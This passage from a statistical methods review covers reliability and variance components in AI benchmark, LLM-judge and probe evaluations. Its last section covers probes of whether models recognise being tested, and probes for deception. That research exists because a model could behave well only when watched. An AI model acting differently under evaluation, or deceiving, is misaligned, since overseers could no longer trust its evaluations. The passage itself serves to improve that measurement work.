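The Spearman–Brown formula from classical theory predicts a reliability of 2r/(1 + r) when a test with reliability r doubles in length. Brennan shows that the formula fails when there is more than one random facet. In the probe example, doubling the prompts from five to ten raises Eρ² from 0.70 to 0.80, but the formula predicts 0.82. The formula assumes that more prompts reduce all the error, but the system × corpus part depends only on the number of corpora. With four corpora, no number of prompts could raise Eρ² above 4/4.25 = 0.94. Researchers can use the same arithmetic to compare ways of spending a fixed budget.

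### The intraclass correlation

Many AI papers report an intraclass correlation, or ICC, instead of Eρ² or Φ. It is the same kind of ratio for a table with systems in the rows and the levels of one facet, often raters, in the columns. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) uses two versions to compare language-model judges with human ones:

ICC(C,1) = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1)MSE)

ICC(A,1) = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1)MSE + k(MSC − MSE)/n)

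MSR, MSC and MSE are the mean squares for rows, columns and residual, with n rows and k columns. The C in ICC(C,1) stands for consistency, which ignores any constant difference between columns, and the A in ICC(A,1) stands for absolute agreement, which counts it. The 1 means that the coefficient describes a single column rather than the average of all k. With one random facet, ICC(C,1) estimates Eρ² for one level and ICC(A,1) estimates Φ. The versions for an average of k columns match the coefficients for k levels, as the documentation of AIMS Foundations' open-source *torch_measure.metrics.generalizability* (2026) notes. NCME adds that Eρ² in this design is identical to Cronbach's alpha, a common reliability coefficient in psychology.

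*ICCDesign* (2026), a software package for planning such studies, also includes a one-way ICC for nested designs, such as those where each system has its own prompts. In these designs, there is no difference between consistency and agreement.

An ICC handles one facet at a time, and any interaction between systems and a facet held constant counts as signal. Suppose the researcher had used all four corpora but only one prompt. The system effect and the system × prompt effect would be inseparable, with a combined variance of 4 + 6 = 10, and the residual variance would be 1 + 5 = 6. The expected mean squares would be 46 for systems, 16 for corpora and 6 for the residual, so ICC(C,1) would be 40/64 = 0.63 and ICC(A,1) would be 40/68 = 0.59. For the average over the four corpora, the consistency ICC would be 10/(10 + 1.5) = 0.87.

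A paper could correctly report that 0.87 as high reliability for a claim about that prompt, but the same design has a reliability of 0.35 for a claim about prompts in general, as the table above shows. To interpret an ICC, a reader therefore needs to know which facet formed the columns and what the researcher held constant.

### Three ways to estimate the components

The ANOVA method, also called the method of moments, estimates the variance components by solving the mean-square equations. It takes a few lines of arithmetic, and its estimates are right on average whether or not the effects are normally distributed. Missing scores are a problem, however, because the equations assume the same number of scores in every cell. The software from AIMS Foundations rejects a table with an empty cell. *Safety Under Scaffolding* had no score for one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on its sycophancy benchmark,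 so the analysis dropped that model entirely and used the remaining five.

Restricted maximum likelihood, or REML, searches for the components that make the observed scores most probable, with an adjustment for having estimated the means from the same data. It doesn't allow components below zero, and it can use an incomplete table. The standard R function for mixed models, lmer, uses REML by default, and the R package that Huebner and Lucht demonstrate relies on it. For the probe example, the model is

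`score ~ (1|system) + (1|prompt) + (1|corpus) + (1|system:prompt) + (1|system:corpus) + (1|prompt:corpus)`

The three-way interaction is absent because it is the residual.

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution for each component and updates it with the scores. This gives a range of plausible values for each component and for any coefficient computed from them. *Knowledge without Wisdom* obtains intervals for its reliability coefficients in this way. However, the prior matters when a facet has few levels. Four corpora contain little information about how much corpora vary, so two analysts with different reasonable priors can get clearly different answers, and both should state their priors.

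With a complete table and no estimates below zero, ANOVA and REML give the same components. NCME says all three approaches usually give very similar results unless there are negative estimates. Anand chose ANOVA because the study refitted the model for many sets of judges and hundreds of simulated data sets, and ANOVA's formula is much faster than REML's search, but considers REML better for a single final fit. For an ordinary study with a complete table, running both is a sensible check, since a disagreement probably means that a component is close to zero.

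### Negative estimates

An ANOVA estimate of a variance component can be negative, even though a variance can't, because the estimate is based on a difference between noisy mean squares. If the prompt × corpus mean square had been 4 instead of 5, the estimate for that component would have been (4 − 5)/10 = −0.1. Negative estimates occur about half the time when the true component is zero, and they can also occur when it is positive. In the probe example, if the true corpus component were 1, its estimate would be negative in about 8% of studies of this size, because it depends on only four corpora.

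Analysts handle negative variance estimates in different ways. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* keeps a negative value while solving for the remaining components, then sets it to zero in the results. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* sets negative values to zero before computing the coefficients. Anand sets them to zero when reporting shares of variance but keeps the raw values when computing the error. Keeping the raw values makes the error slightly smaller, which is cautious when the claim is that benchmarks are noisy, but not when the claim is that a ranking is secure.

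The choice of how to handle a negative estimate often matters little. For example, if the system × corpus mean square had been 3, its variance component would have been −0.4. Keeping that negative value throughout gives an Eρ² of 0.76 for the full average. Replacing it with zero, before or after solving for the system component, gives 0.75.

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* explains that a negative variance estimate means the design can't separate the facet from noise. The facet may still have an effect. The paper sets such components to zero and reports which ones it changed, which seems the best practice, since readers could mistake an unexplained zero in a table for a finding. REML hides the problem because its estimate stops at zero, as it did for the model-family component in Noël's fit with seven models.

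Researchers can test whether a variance component is zero by comparing the model's fit with and without it. The usual p-value for this comparison is about twice as large as it should be, because a variance can't be negative and so an estimate of a zero variance can err only upward. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends checking instead whether including the component changes the conclusion. An interaction that lowers the reliability from 0.9 to 0.6 belongs in the model, but a statistically significant one that doesn't change the ranking may not be worth including.

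### Right-or-wrong scores

In the probe example, each score is an accuracy over many test items, so a linear model is reasonable unless the accuracies are close to 0% or 100%. Researchers sometimes analyse the individual answers instead, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and add test items as another facet.

The linear model works for right-or-wrong marks if the researcher wants to describe accuracy. The components are then variances in the probability of a right answer, and the D-study formula predicts the error of an average accuracy. The residual is large because a system that answers correctly with probability q produces marks with variance q(1 − q), which is 0.25 at q = 0.5. With one attempt per item, the residual also contains the system × item interaction.

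A logistic model instead adds up the effects on the log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)). An increase of one unit raises accuracy from 50% to 73%, or from 95% to 98%. If two systems are one unit apart under every prompt, their accuracies can differ by 23 points under a hard prompt and 3 points under an easy one. Only the linear model counts this change in the gap as a system × prompt interaction, even though the same system is ahead under both prompts.

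The two models give coefficients that mean different things. The log-odds coefficient leaves out the q(1 − q) noise, and Stanford AIMS Lab calls it an idealized reliability, which would apply if we could observe the log-odds directly. For example, suppose all items are equally hard, there is no interaction, and the systems' log-odds are normally distributed around zero with a variance of 1. The log-odds coefficient is then 1, because the systems are the only source of variation. But systems account for only 0.17 of the variance in a single mark, and 0.95 of the variance in an accuracy over 100 items. A paper that reports accuracies should therefore use a coefficient on the accuracy scale, even if it fitted a logistic model.

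### Too few levels

Some of the component estimates are very imprecise. If the effects are normally distributed, the 95% interval for an expected mean square with 3 degrees of freedom runs from 0.32 to 13.9 times its estimate. For the four corpora, that is from about 19 to 834. If we treat the other mean squares as exact, the corpus component, which the table gives as 1, could be anywhere from 0.2 to 16. The choice of corpus could therefore matter very little or more than anything else.

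The number of systems limits how precisely the coefficient can be estimated. For the full average, Eρ² equals 1 − (29 + 10 − 5)/114 = 0.70. The mean square for systems, 114, has 9 degrees of freedom and a 95% interval from about 54 to 380, so Eρ² could be between 0.37 and 0.91. With four systems and the same mean squares, the interval for Eρ² would have run from 0.07 to 0.98. Both ranges are slightly too narrow because they ignore the uncertainty in the other mean squares. Testing the same few systems under more prompts reduces the error in their scores, but it doesn't show how much systems in general differ.

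The coefficient of 0.25 in *Safety Under Scaffolding* has such a wide interval because it was estimated from only five models. It was above 0.70 in 18% of the bootstrap samples, each of which repeats the analysis on five models drawn at random, with replacement, from the original five. The bootstrap is rough with so few models, since each sample contains only three or four different ones on average. The paper also predicts a coefficient of 0.51 for a larger study with eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks, but this prediction uses the same variance components and is no more certain than they are.

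### When the systems are alike

A low coefficient can mean that the error is large or that the systems are nearly equal. Suppose the researcher replaces the ten recipes with ten that are much more alike, so that the system component falls from 4 to 0.5 while every error component stays the same. With all five prompts and four corpora, Eρ² falls from 0.70 to 0.5/2.2 = 0.23. If the recipes range from very poor to excellent, with a system component of 40, Eρ² rises to 0.96. The standard error of a gap between two recipes is 1.8 points in all three cases. An evaluator could therefore raise the coefficient by adding a few old, weak systems to the comparison, without measuring any system more precisely.

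In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, safety calibration was the only trait with a coefficient below 0.80. Its coefficient was 0.60 because nearly all the models scored close to the maximum, which left little variance between them. The raters did not disagree about it unusually often. In Anand's study of language-model judges, systems accounted for 16.6% of the variance on a set of items selected for telling systems apart, but only 1.9% among ten current frontier models. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark of difficult user requests, the drop was smaller, from 19.2% to 15.7%. A published coefficient from a wide range of models may therefore be of little use for judging the reliability of a comparison between two of the best.

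A benchmark can have a high overall reliability coefficient even when the order of its top five models is mostly due to chance, because test items that nearly every strong model gets right still separate the weak models. Stanford AIMS Lab therefore suggests computing reliability separately at different levels of ability.

The error in score units doesn't have this weakness, and it needs to appear beside the coefficient. A useful form is the minimum detectable difference, 1.96√(2σ²_δ), which is the gap that two equal systems would exceed only 5% of the time. In the probe example, it is 9.6 points with one prompt and one corpus, and 3.6 points with the full average. If one recipe is truly 3.6 points better than another, the observed gap will fall short of 3.6 about half the time, so a study that has to find a gap of that size needs a smaller error. Anand treats the minimum detectable difference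 as the main result and gives Eρ² only as an interval. The formula for the difference does not contain the system component, which is the hardest to estimate. The bootstrap interval for the difference was about 7% either side of the estimate, while the interval for the system component was wider than the estimate itself, even with 42 systems.

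## Benchmark scores: items, prompts, judges and repeated runs

Most benchmarks don't publish enough information to estimate these components. Messing surveyed thirteen widely used benchmarks and annotation studies and found only four whose reported errors account for the choice of items or votes. None of the thirteen separated the effects of prompt wording, temperature (which controls how random a model's word choices are) and interactions. Messing's experiments vary these factors in combination, and the paper calls their combined effect total evaluation error.

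### The model behind total evaluation error

An evaluation often involves two language models, one that answers the questions and one that judges the answers. Messing analyses one of them at a time. For the judge, an item is a question together with one system's response to it, and "prompt" means the wording of the judge's instructions. The score is

Y = μ + item + prompt + temperature + judge + two-way interactions + cell error + repeat error

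The cell error is specific to one combination of item, prompt, temperature and judge. The repeat error is the difference between identical calls. Items, prompts and repeats are random facets in this model, while temperatures and judges are fixed because evaluators choose them deliberately and rarely use more than a few.

The probe example in the previous section was about ranking systems. Here the aim is to estimate an average score, such as the share of responses that are safe. With N items, V prompts, M judges and R repeats at one temperature, the error variance of that average is

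σ²_i/N + σ²_p/V + σ²_j/M + σ²_ip/(NV) + σ²_ij/(NM) + σ²_pj/(VM) + σ²_e/(NVM) + σ²_r/(NVMR)

where i, p and j stand for item, prompt and judge, and e and r for the two kinds of error. Two more terms cover the way items and prompts respond to temperature. Adding items shrinks only the terms with N in the denominator. The prompt, judge and prompt × judge terms stay the same size however many items the evaluator adds.

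### Judges on safety items

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons that tests whether a model responds safely to hazardous requests. Messing took 36 of its requests, three from each of twelve hazard categories, and collected responses from four models, which gave 141 usable items. Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) marked every item as safe or unsafe under five prompt wordings and three temperatures, with eight runs of each combination, a total of 50,760 calls. About 94% of the verdicts were "safe", so most of the variation came from a few borderline responses.

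| Source | Share of the error variance of the average |
|---|---|
| Judge panel | 43.8% |
| Items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item × judge | 16.7% |
| Prompt × judge | 12.4% |
| Prompt wording | under 0.5% |
| Repeat error | under 0.5% |

The tiny share for prompt wording covers only the effect that a wording has on all three judges alike. The 12.4% for prompt × judge is the effect of wording that differs from judge to judge. An evaluator with a single judge could not separate the two effects.

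Messing used the components to predict the error of other designs. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cuts the standard error by 49% but requires nine times as many calls. The full design, with five prompts and eight repeats, requires 120 times as many calls as the simplest one and lowers the error by only another 5%.

The large judge share applies to a claim about a level, such as "94% of responses are safe". When the same judges score every system, much of a judge's leniency cancels in the comparison. A ranking depends instead on whether some judges favour particular systems, and Messing acknowledges that the model leaves this interaction out. The 43.8% is therefore not an estimate of how secure a ranking of the four models would be.

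### How much three judges can show

A variance component estimated from three judges is very imprecise. If the judges were a random draw from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for their variance would run from about a quarter of the estimate to about forty times it.

Messing also scored 24 of the safety items with three different panels of three judges. Judges' overall leniency accounted for 0.1% of the variance in single scores with the original panel, 0.3% with a panel of open-weight models and 4.0% with a panel of frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The item × judge interaction accounted for 24%, 28% and 61%, respectively. Messing concludes that the disagreement doesn't come from mixing strong and weak judges, since the strongest panel disagreed most. The estimates also depended heavily on the choice of judges, although 24 items is a small test.

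Calling the judges fixed is also inconsistent with including σ²_j/M in the formula. If the claim is only about the average verdict of these three judges, the differences between them add no error, and the term should not be there. If the claim extends to other judges, the term belongs, but then judges are a random facet. Messing computes σ²_j by dividing the sum of squared deviations by M. Estimating the variance among a wider population of judges requires dividing by M − 1, which makes the estimate 1.5 times as large when M is three.

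The paper describes the judge term as dependence on the chosen panel, but includes it in a confidence interval as if the judges had been sampled. With the other components unchanged, removing the term would reduce the standard error for the safety items by 25%. Treating the judges as random would increase it by 10%, before adjusting for having only three judges.

This choice changes the practical advice. The paper's supplement analyzes the safety example with a formula that omits the judge term. Under that formula, doubling the items cuts the error variance by 38.7%, and the supplement recommends adding items while keeping several judges. The main text includes the term and recommends spending on judges first. An evaluator has to decide whether the claim extends to other judges before using either recommendation.

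Sometimes an average over judges has no useful meaning. In another of Messing's experiments, the three judges compared pairs of responses for political ideology. Depending on the wording and temperature, Claude Haiku chose the first response 5 to 15% of the time, GPT-4o 22 to 34%, and Gemini 55 to 71%. The average was 34%, which describes none of them well. Messing left this task out of the tests of interval coverage because a wider interval wouldn't make that average a useful target. Differences in the judges' overall leniency accounted for 21% of the variance in single scores on this task, but only 2% when the judges rated responses from 1 to 5 instead.

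### Exam questions with an answer key

MMLU has an answer key, so it needs no judge, and the prompt is the wording that the tested model sees. Messing put 200 of its questions to three models under five wordings and three temperatures, with eight repeats. The results show how a facet can look negligible and still matter. The variance of a single answer splits as follows:

| Source | Share of single-answer variance |
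|---|---|
| Items within categories | 43.4% |
| Item × model | 20.6% |
| Residual, mainly randomness in the answers | 19.8% |
| Item × prompt | 7.6% |
| Differences between categories | 6.2% |
| Prompt × model | 1.5% |
| Prompt | 0.5% |
| Model | 0.5% |

The supplement calls prompt sensitivity negligible based on the 0.5%. However, a benchmark score is an average over many questions. For one model answering 200 questions once under one wording, averaging divides the five largest components by 200, which reduces their total from 97.6 to 0.49. The two prompt components total 2.0 and don't shrink, so they make up 80% of the error variance of the average. A standard error based only on the spread across questions would be about 56% too small, close to the 57% that Messing found by comparing the two kinds of standard error directly.

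Even so, the usual 95% intervals covered each model's average 93% of the time, because wording had little effect on two of the three models. The average prompt component overstates the risk for those two models and understates it for the third.

Messing also tested whether allocating calls differently would bring the estimate closer to the accuracy given by the answer key. One plan was to ask each question three times with the same wording. Another was to ask each question once and use the remaining calls for more questions. The third was to allocate calls based on the variance components, which meant adding questions first and then, once all 200 were in use, adding wordings. At large call budgets, the third plan had half the error of the first. The second plan stopped improving when it ran out of questions.

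Part of that advantage comes from the small pool of questions. The full exam has about 14,000, so a real evaluator could add many more, though the error from using only one wording would remain. The third plan's intervals covered the true accuracy at least 98% of the time, so they were somewhat wider than necessary.

### Coverage and accuracy on Chatbot Arena

Messing simulated an extreme case in which prompts, judges and temperatures all had sizeable effects of similar size. With only one setting of each, the usual interval narrowed around the wrong value as items were added, covering the true average 45% of the time with 20 items and 5% with 2,000. Sampling three prompts and including them in the model raised coverage to about 52%. Adding three judges raised it to about 84%, and adding three temperatures brought it to the intended 95%.

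On the Chatbot Arena data, the coverage of intervals based on a single judge and wording also fell as contests were added. Coverage stayed at 95% or above when the interval accounted for variation across both judges and wordings. The target was the average over the same judges and wordings, so the result doesn't show that the interval would cover an average over other judges.

Averaging also improved agreement with human votes, an outside standard. When judges rated each response from 1 to 5, averaging over judges and wordings raised agreement from 67.0% to 74.9%. When judges picked the better response directly, agreement rose from 68.3% to 71.9%. The larger gain with ratings may come partly from ties, since a single judge often gives two responses the same rating, while averages of fifteen ratings are rarely equal.

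Disagreement among judges can also identify items that need human review. In a test with nine human raters and 50 responses about state institutions, Messing sorted the responses by how much the verdict varied across judges, wordings and temperatures. The models matched the human majority on every response in the most stable third, but on only 55% of those in the least stable third.

Developers can exploit the same variance by submitting many versions of a model and publishing the best score. The expected gain from 27 versions is about two standard deviations of the noise. Messing chose that number because Meta had reportedly tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before launching Llama 4. On Arena's Elo rating scale, the gain would be 45 points with human voters and 56 with one judge model and one wording. Averaging over three judges and five wordings would reduce the gain to 32.

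### This benchmark or questions like it

How much the test items contribute to the error depends on whether the claim extends beyond those items. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) formalise this distinction, between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3). They evaluated 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

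For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so the only error comes from inconsistency in the model's answers. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, also includes differences in difficulty between questions. NIST therefore finds it too large for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. In Miller's example, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. With four answers per question, the standard error for benchmark accuracy is then 58% of the one for generalized accuracy.

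Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, which is the logistic model from the previous section with random effects for the questions. Its intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower than those from simple averages, but it makes more assumptions about the data. The model also estimates the difficulty of each question. On GPQA-Diamond, these estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned.

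The model splits the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency within each question. It has no separate component for prompt wording, so generalizing to new questions this way does not cover new wordings.

The same distinction applies to the MMLU results. If the claim covers only Messing's 200 questions, differences in difficulty between them no longer count as error. For one model answering each question once under one wording, the two prompt components then make up 94% of the error variance instead of 80%.

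### Why studies disagree about prompts

Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, collected more than a million scores from four open-weight judges in 27 languages. They compared nine prompting strategies, such as asking the judge to reason step by step, giving it worked examples, or translating its instructions into the language of the text. Most of the scored texts were human-written reference answers, so that differences in scores would come mainly from the judging.

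The measure η² is a factor's sum of squares divided by the total sum of squares, which gives the factor's share of the variation in single scores.

| Task | Judge | Strategy | Judge × strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 0.087 | 0.012 | 0.056 |
| Summarisation | 0.438 | 0.057 | 0.165 |
| Question answering | 0.251 | 0.059 | 0.247 |
| Mathematics | 0.222 | 0.036 | 0.297 |
| Translation | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.017 |

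Over all tasks, the judge has about seven times as large an effect as the strategy. But the interaction between them is more than four times as large as the effect of strategy alone, so the prompt does matter, and its effect depends on the judge. Translating the instructions raised the average score from Google's Gemma 3 by 0.83 on the five-point scale and lowered the average from Cohere's Aya Expanse by 0.32. Averaging over judges hides most of the prompt's effect, as it did for wording on the safety items.

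The judge's share also differs greatly between tasks, at 0.006 for translation and 0.438 for summarisation. The translation figure is low partly because of one large dataset of machine translations whose quality varied between languages. Without that dataset, the judge's share is 0.048 and the interaction's is 0.114. Part of the interaction elsewhere comes from Gemma, which gave unusually low scores under the plainest prompt and ordinary scores under the rest. These shares describe the four judges and nine strategies in the study, and Mehrabi and colleagues did not estimate how much judges or strategies vary in general.

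Prompts had a much larger effect in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, which collected 100 answers from each of twelve models to each of ten creativity prompts. The prompt explained 36% of the variance in the originality of the answers, and the choice of model explained 41%. The prompt explained only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas in an answer.

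Several differences between the studies probably contribute to the gap. A creativity prompt shapes an entire open-ended answer, whereas a paraphrased instruction to a judge can change only a rating or a letter. The studies also varied their prompts differently. Messing asked a language model for rewordings with the same meaning, and warns that these may be more alike than the wordings different researchers would write, which would make the estimated prompt variance too low. *Brittlebench* used a wider range of meaning-preserving changes and attributes up to half of the variance in performance to them.

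The studies also report different quantities. The creativity study and Mehrabi and colleagues give shares of the variance in single scores, while Messing's main results are shares of the error in an average. As the MMLU calculation showed, the same prompt effect can be 2% of the variance in single scores and 80% of the error in an average.

### Repeated runs and temperature zero

Rerunning the same input measures how consistent a model is on that input, but not how the score would change with other questions, another wording or another judge, because all of those stay the same. In Messing's safety data, repeat error was a large part of the variance in single verdicts, but averaging over many calls made it negligible in the final score. An error bar based only on the spread between reruns would have left out nearly all the uncertainty in that score.

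Repeats are more useful for comparing two models on the same questions. Wang separates prediction noise, the variation in answers to the same question, from data noise, the variation due to which questions are drawn. In paired comparisons, much of the shared question difficulty cancels, so prediction noise usually exceeds data noise, and averaging several answers per question can make a real difference easier to detect. Messing's low estimate of the value of repeats applies to a single average, where question difficulty doesn't cancel. It also comes mostly from calls that returned one number or letter, and randomness has more chances to change the result in a long chain of reasoning.

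Repeats can help more on one task than on another, even when the average scores are the same. NIST gives the example of two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. In one, the models answer questions about small tables of data, and in the other, they judge whether an argument is logically valid. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but their performance varied more between table questions. Repeats would therefore help more on the logic task, and extra questions would help more on the table task.

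Many evaluators set the temperature to zero to avoid randomness. A model gives each possible next token k a raw score z_k, and the probability of choosing that token is proportional to exp(z_k/T), where T is the temperature. As T approaches zero, the highest-scoring token gets all the probability, even if its score is only slightly higher than the next. Repeated runs then agree, but this doesn't mean the model was confident.

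Suppose a test has 100 questions with two options each. The model is certain of the right answer to 60 questions and certain of the wrong answer to 20. On the other 20, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.55. At temperature 1, it scores 71 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2 between runs. At temperature zero, it scores 80 every time. If a new wording lowers that probability to 0.45 on those 20 questions, the average at temperature 1 falls from 71 to 69, but the score at temperature zero falls from 80 to 60. Reruns at temperature zero would show no variation under either wording.

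When a model reasons at length before answering, each early choice of token affects everything after it. Messing points out that a run at temperature 0 follows only one of the many paths the model might have taken, and its answer may not be typical. Partly for this reason, Messing treats temperature as a fixed facet. Scores at temperature 0 and temperature 1 describe different ways of using the model, and their average may describe neither.

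Repeated runs at temperature zero are not always identical. Small numerical differences in the computing infrastructure can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is selected, and Messing cites a case in which results moved by up to nine percentage points. Repeats at temperature zero can detect this instability. To find out how close the model came to giving a different answer, the evaluator has to sample at a higher temperature or look at the token probabilities.

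## Probe scores: the wording of the contrast prompts

The wording of a benchmark prompt affects how a model answers. In a probe study, wording also affects the probe itself, because the researcher builds the probe from prompts. Much of the evidence on this comes from studies of whether language models represent the fact that they are being tested. A model that recognised tests could behave well only when tested, so several groups have compared probe scores across models to see whether larger models recognise tests better.

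### From two sets of prompts to one score

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, introduced the method that these groups use and applied it to Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They started with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. In one pair, a user asks whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated, and the assistant answers "Yes" in one version and "No" in the other. At every layer, they subtracted the average "deployment" activation at the answer token from the average "testing" activation, then scaled the resulting direction to a length of 1.

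To score a new text, they took the dot product of each token's activation with the direction and averaged the results over the tokens. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for testing and (1, 2) for deployment. The direction before scaling would be the difference, (2, −1). A text with the activation (4, 1) would score 4×2 − 1×1 = 7, and one with (1, 3) would score 1×2 − 3×1 = −1.

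Nguyen and colleagues scored 400 prompts from the public Situational Awareness Dataset, half labelled as testing and half as deployment. They computed the AUROC at each of the model's 80 layers and kept the best, which was 0.816 at layer 23. A random direction at that layer reached 0.517. The comparison is biased toward the real direction, because they chose the layer where it scored highest on those same 400 prompts.

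Two later studies used the recipe to compare models and got conflicting results. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that scores rose with size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested 11 models and found no such trend. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the best AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion, and then partly recovered. In Google's Gemma 2 family, it fell steadily with size, from 0.756 to 0.586. Each study built its directions from a single set of contrast prompts.

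### Thirty-six wrappers on four models

Noël tested whether the choice of contrast prompts could produce this kind of disagreement. The study crossed six ways of announcing an evaluation with six ways of describing ordinary use, and put each of the 36 wrappers around the same tasks, so the directions they give differ only because of the framing. Noël built all 36 directions in four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and scored them on the same 400 prompts as the earlier studies. The score is the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| over the layers.

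The three wrappers below share an evaluation framing, which tells the model that an oversight team is monitoring the session. They differ only in the deployment framing.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A request to a live application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
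| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher using the agent framing would conclude that larger models represent testing more strongly, while one using the private chat would conclude the opposite. The private chat result comes entirely from the smallest model, since the other three have nearly equal scores. Across all 36 wrappers, the correlation between model size and probe score ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative.

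Correlations over four models vary widely by chance, so the range alone is weak evidence. Noël calculates that if every wrapper's slope were equally likely to be positive or negative, there would be an 83% chance of finding both signs under each of the six evaluation framings. Splitting the scoring prompts in half at random and fitting each wrapper's slope in each half gives better evidence. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, which corresponds to 0.87 for the full set of prompts. The wording therefore has a repeatable effect on how these four models compare. But both halves use the same four models, so the check doesn't show that a wrapper's slope would hold for other models of the same sizes.

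The directions also depend on the wrapper. Noël measured how similar two directions are by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Across ten models from four families, two directions built from the same wrapper on separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while two directions from different wrappers had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

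### Why extra items hardly help

In the Qwen2.5 study, the model accounts for 0.8% of the variance in the scores, and the generalizability coefficient for ranking models with one wrapper is 0.018. The wrapper × model interaction is 13.4 times as large as the item × model interaction. Noël divided the items into four blocks, and for k wrappers and n blocks the coefficient is

Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_e/(kn))

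where m, w and i stand for model, wrapper and item, and e for the residual. If we set the model component to 1, the published coefficients imply that the wrapper × model component is about 46, the item × model component about 3.4 and the residual about 33.

| Wrappers | Blocks of items | Error variance (model component = 1) | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 82 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 4 | 55 | 0.018 |
| 1 | unlimited | 46 | 0.021 |
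| unlimited | 4 | 0.85 | 0.541 |

Unlimited items would remove the residual and the item × model error, but the 46 would remain because every item is scored along a direction from the same wrapper. Adding wrappers reduces both the 46 and the residual. The 0.541 is a ceiling only for a study with that many items, and increasing both wrappers and items could raise the coefficient further.

The lack of a stable ranking is also visible without fitting a statistical model. The smallest of the four models scored highest under 11 of the 36 wrappers, and the largest scored highest under 14. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.066 across the wrappers. Its median was 0.74 in simulated studies with the same design in which the models really differed.

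The coefficient is low partly because the four models score similarly on this measure. Averaged over wrappers, their scores span only 0.023, whereas their published scores span 0.102. The published scores come from one set of contrast prompts, and these results give no reason to expect the same gap with another set.

The reliability estimate also depends on how the analyst counts the wrappers. An average over all 36 contains only six evaluation framings. An unusual response to one of them affects six wrappers, so averaging reduces the error from evaluation framings by a factor of 6 rather than 36. The same is true of the deployment framings. Treating the wrappers as 36 independent draws underestimates the error from each of these two sources by six sevenths. Noël's coefficient for the full set is 0.257 when the analysis accounts for the crossing and 0.629 when it does not. Neither value is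 directly comparable with the 0.018, whose components would give at most 0.44 for 36 independent wrappers, so the difference between 0.257 and 0.629 matters more than either value.

The evaluation framings seem to interact more strongly with the model than the deployment framings do. Their interaction was 7.4 times as large, though the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.03 to 53.

### Unstated implementation choices

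Published descriptions of this recipe usually don't specify which layers are eligible to be the best one, whether to leave out blank tokens before averaging, whether to cut long prompts short, or how to encode line breaks. Noël wrote 12 versions that all fit the published description and added them to the design as another facet. Implementation became the largest single component, at 27.5% of the variance. The coefficient was 0.526 with the implementation held fixed and 0.041 when the result also had to extend to other implementations. At one point in the project, a file conversion changed the line breaks and reversed the sign of a main result, although line breaks seem the least likely of these choices to matter.

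Whether this variance counts as error depends on the claim. A group that runs one published pipeline on all its models can treat the implementation as fixed, and the 27.5% then affects its ranking only through choices that suit some models better than others. The figure matters most when a reader compares scores from different papers or tries to reproduce a score from a paper's description.

Researchers sometimes have good reasons to vary the implementation between models. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, found that reading activations at a fixed position often picked up padding or an end-of-text marker, so they adjusted the position for each model architecture. This avoids that error, but part of any difference between two architectures could come from the change in position. Position can have a large effect. In *A Model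 Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, one direction had an AUROC of 0.931 on a set of reasoning problems when the researchers read the activations just before the model began to reason, and 0.427 when they read them at the start of the reasoning.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions that told the model to be honest or deceptive, the training facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, far more than the layer (2.7%) or the choice of tokens (0.6%). On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

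Both studies find that the contrast prompts matter a great deal, but their percentages measure different things. Natarajan and colleagues analysed one model at a time, so their figures can't show whether the prompts change how models rank. Their instructions also covered different kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment, so part of the 70.6% probably reflects what the prompts asked for rather than how they were worded. They also covered fewer implementation choices and left out details such as line breaks.

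### What the 400 scoring prompts reward

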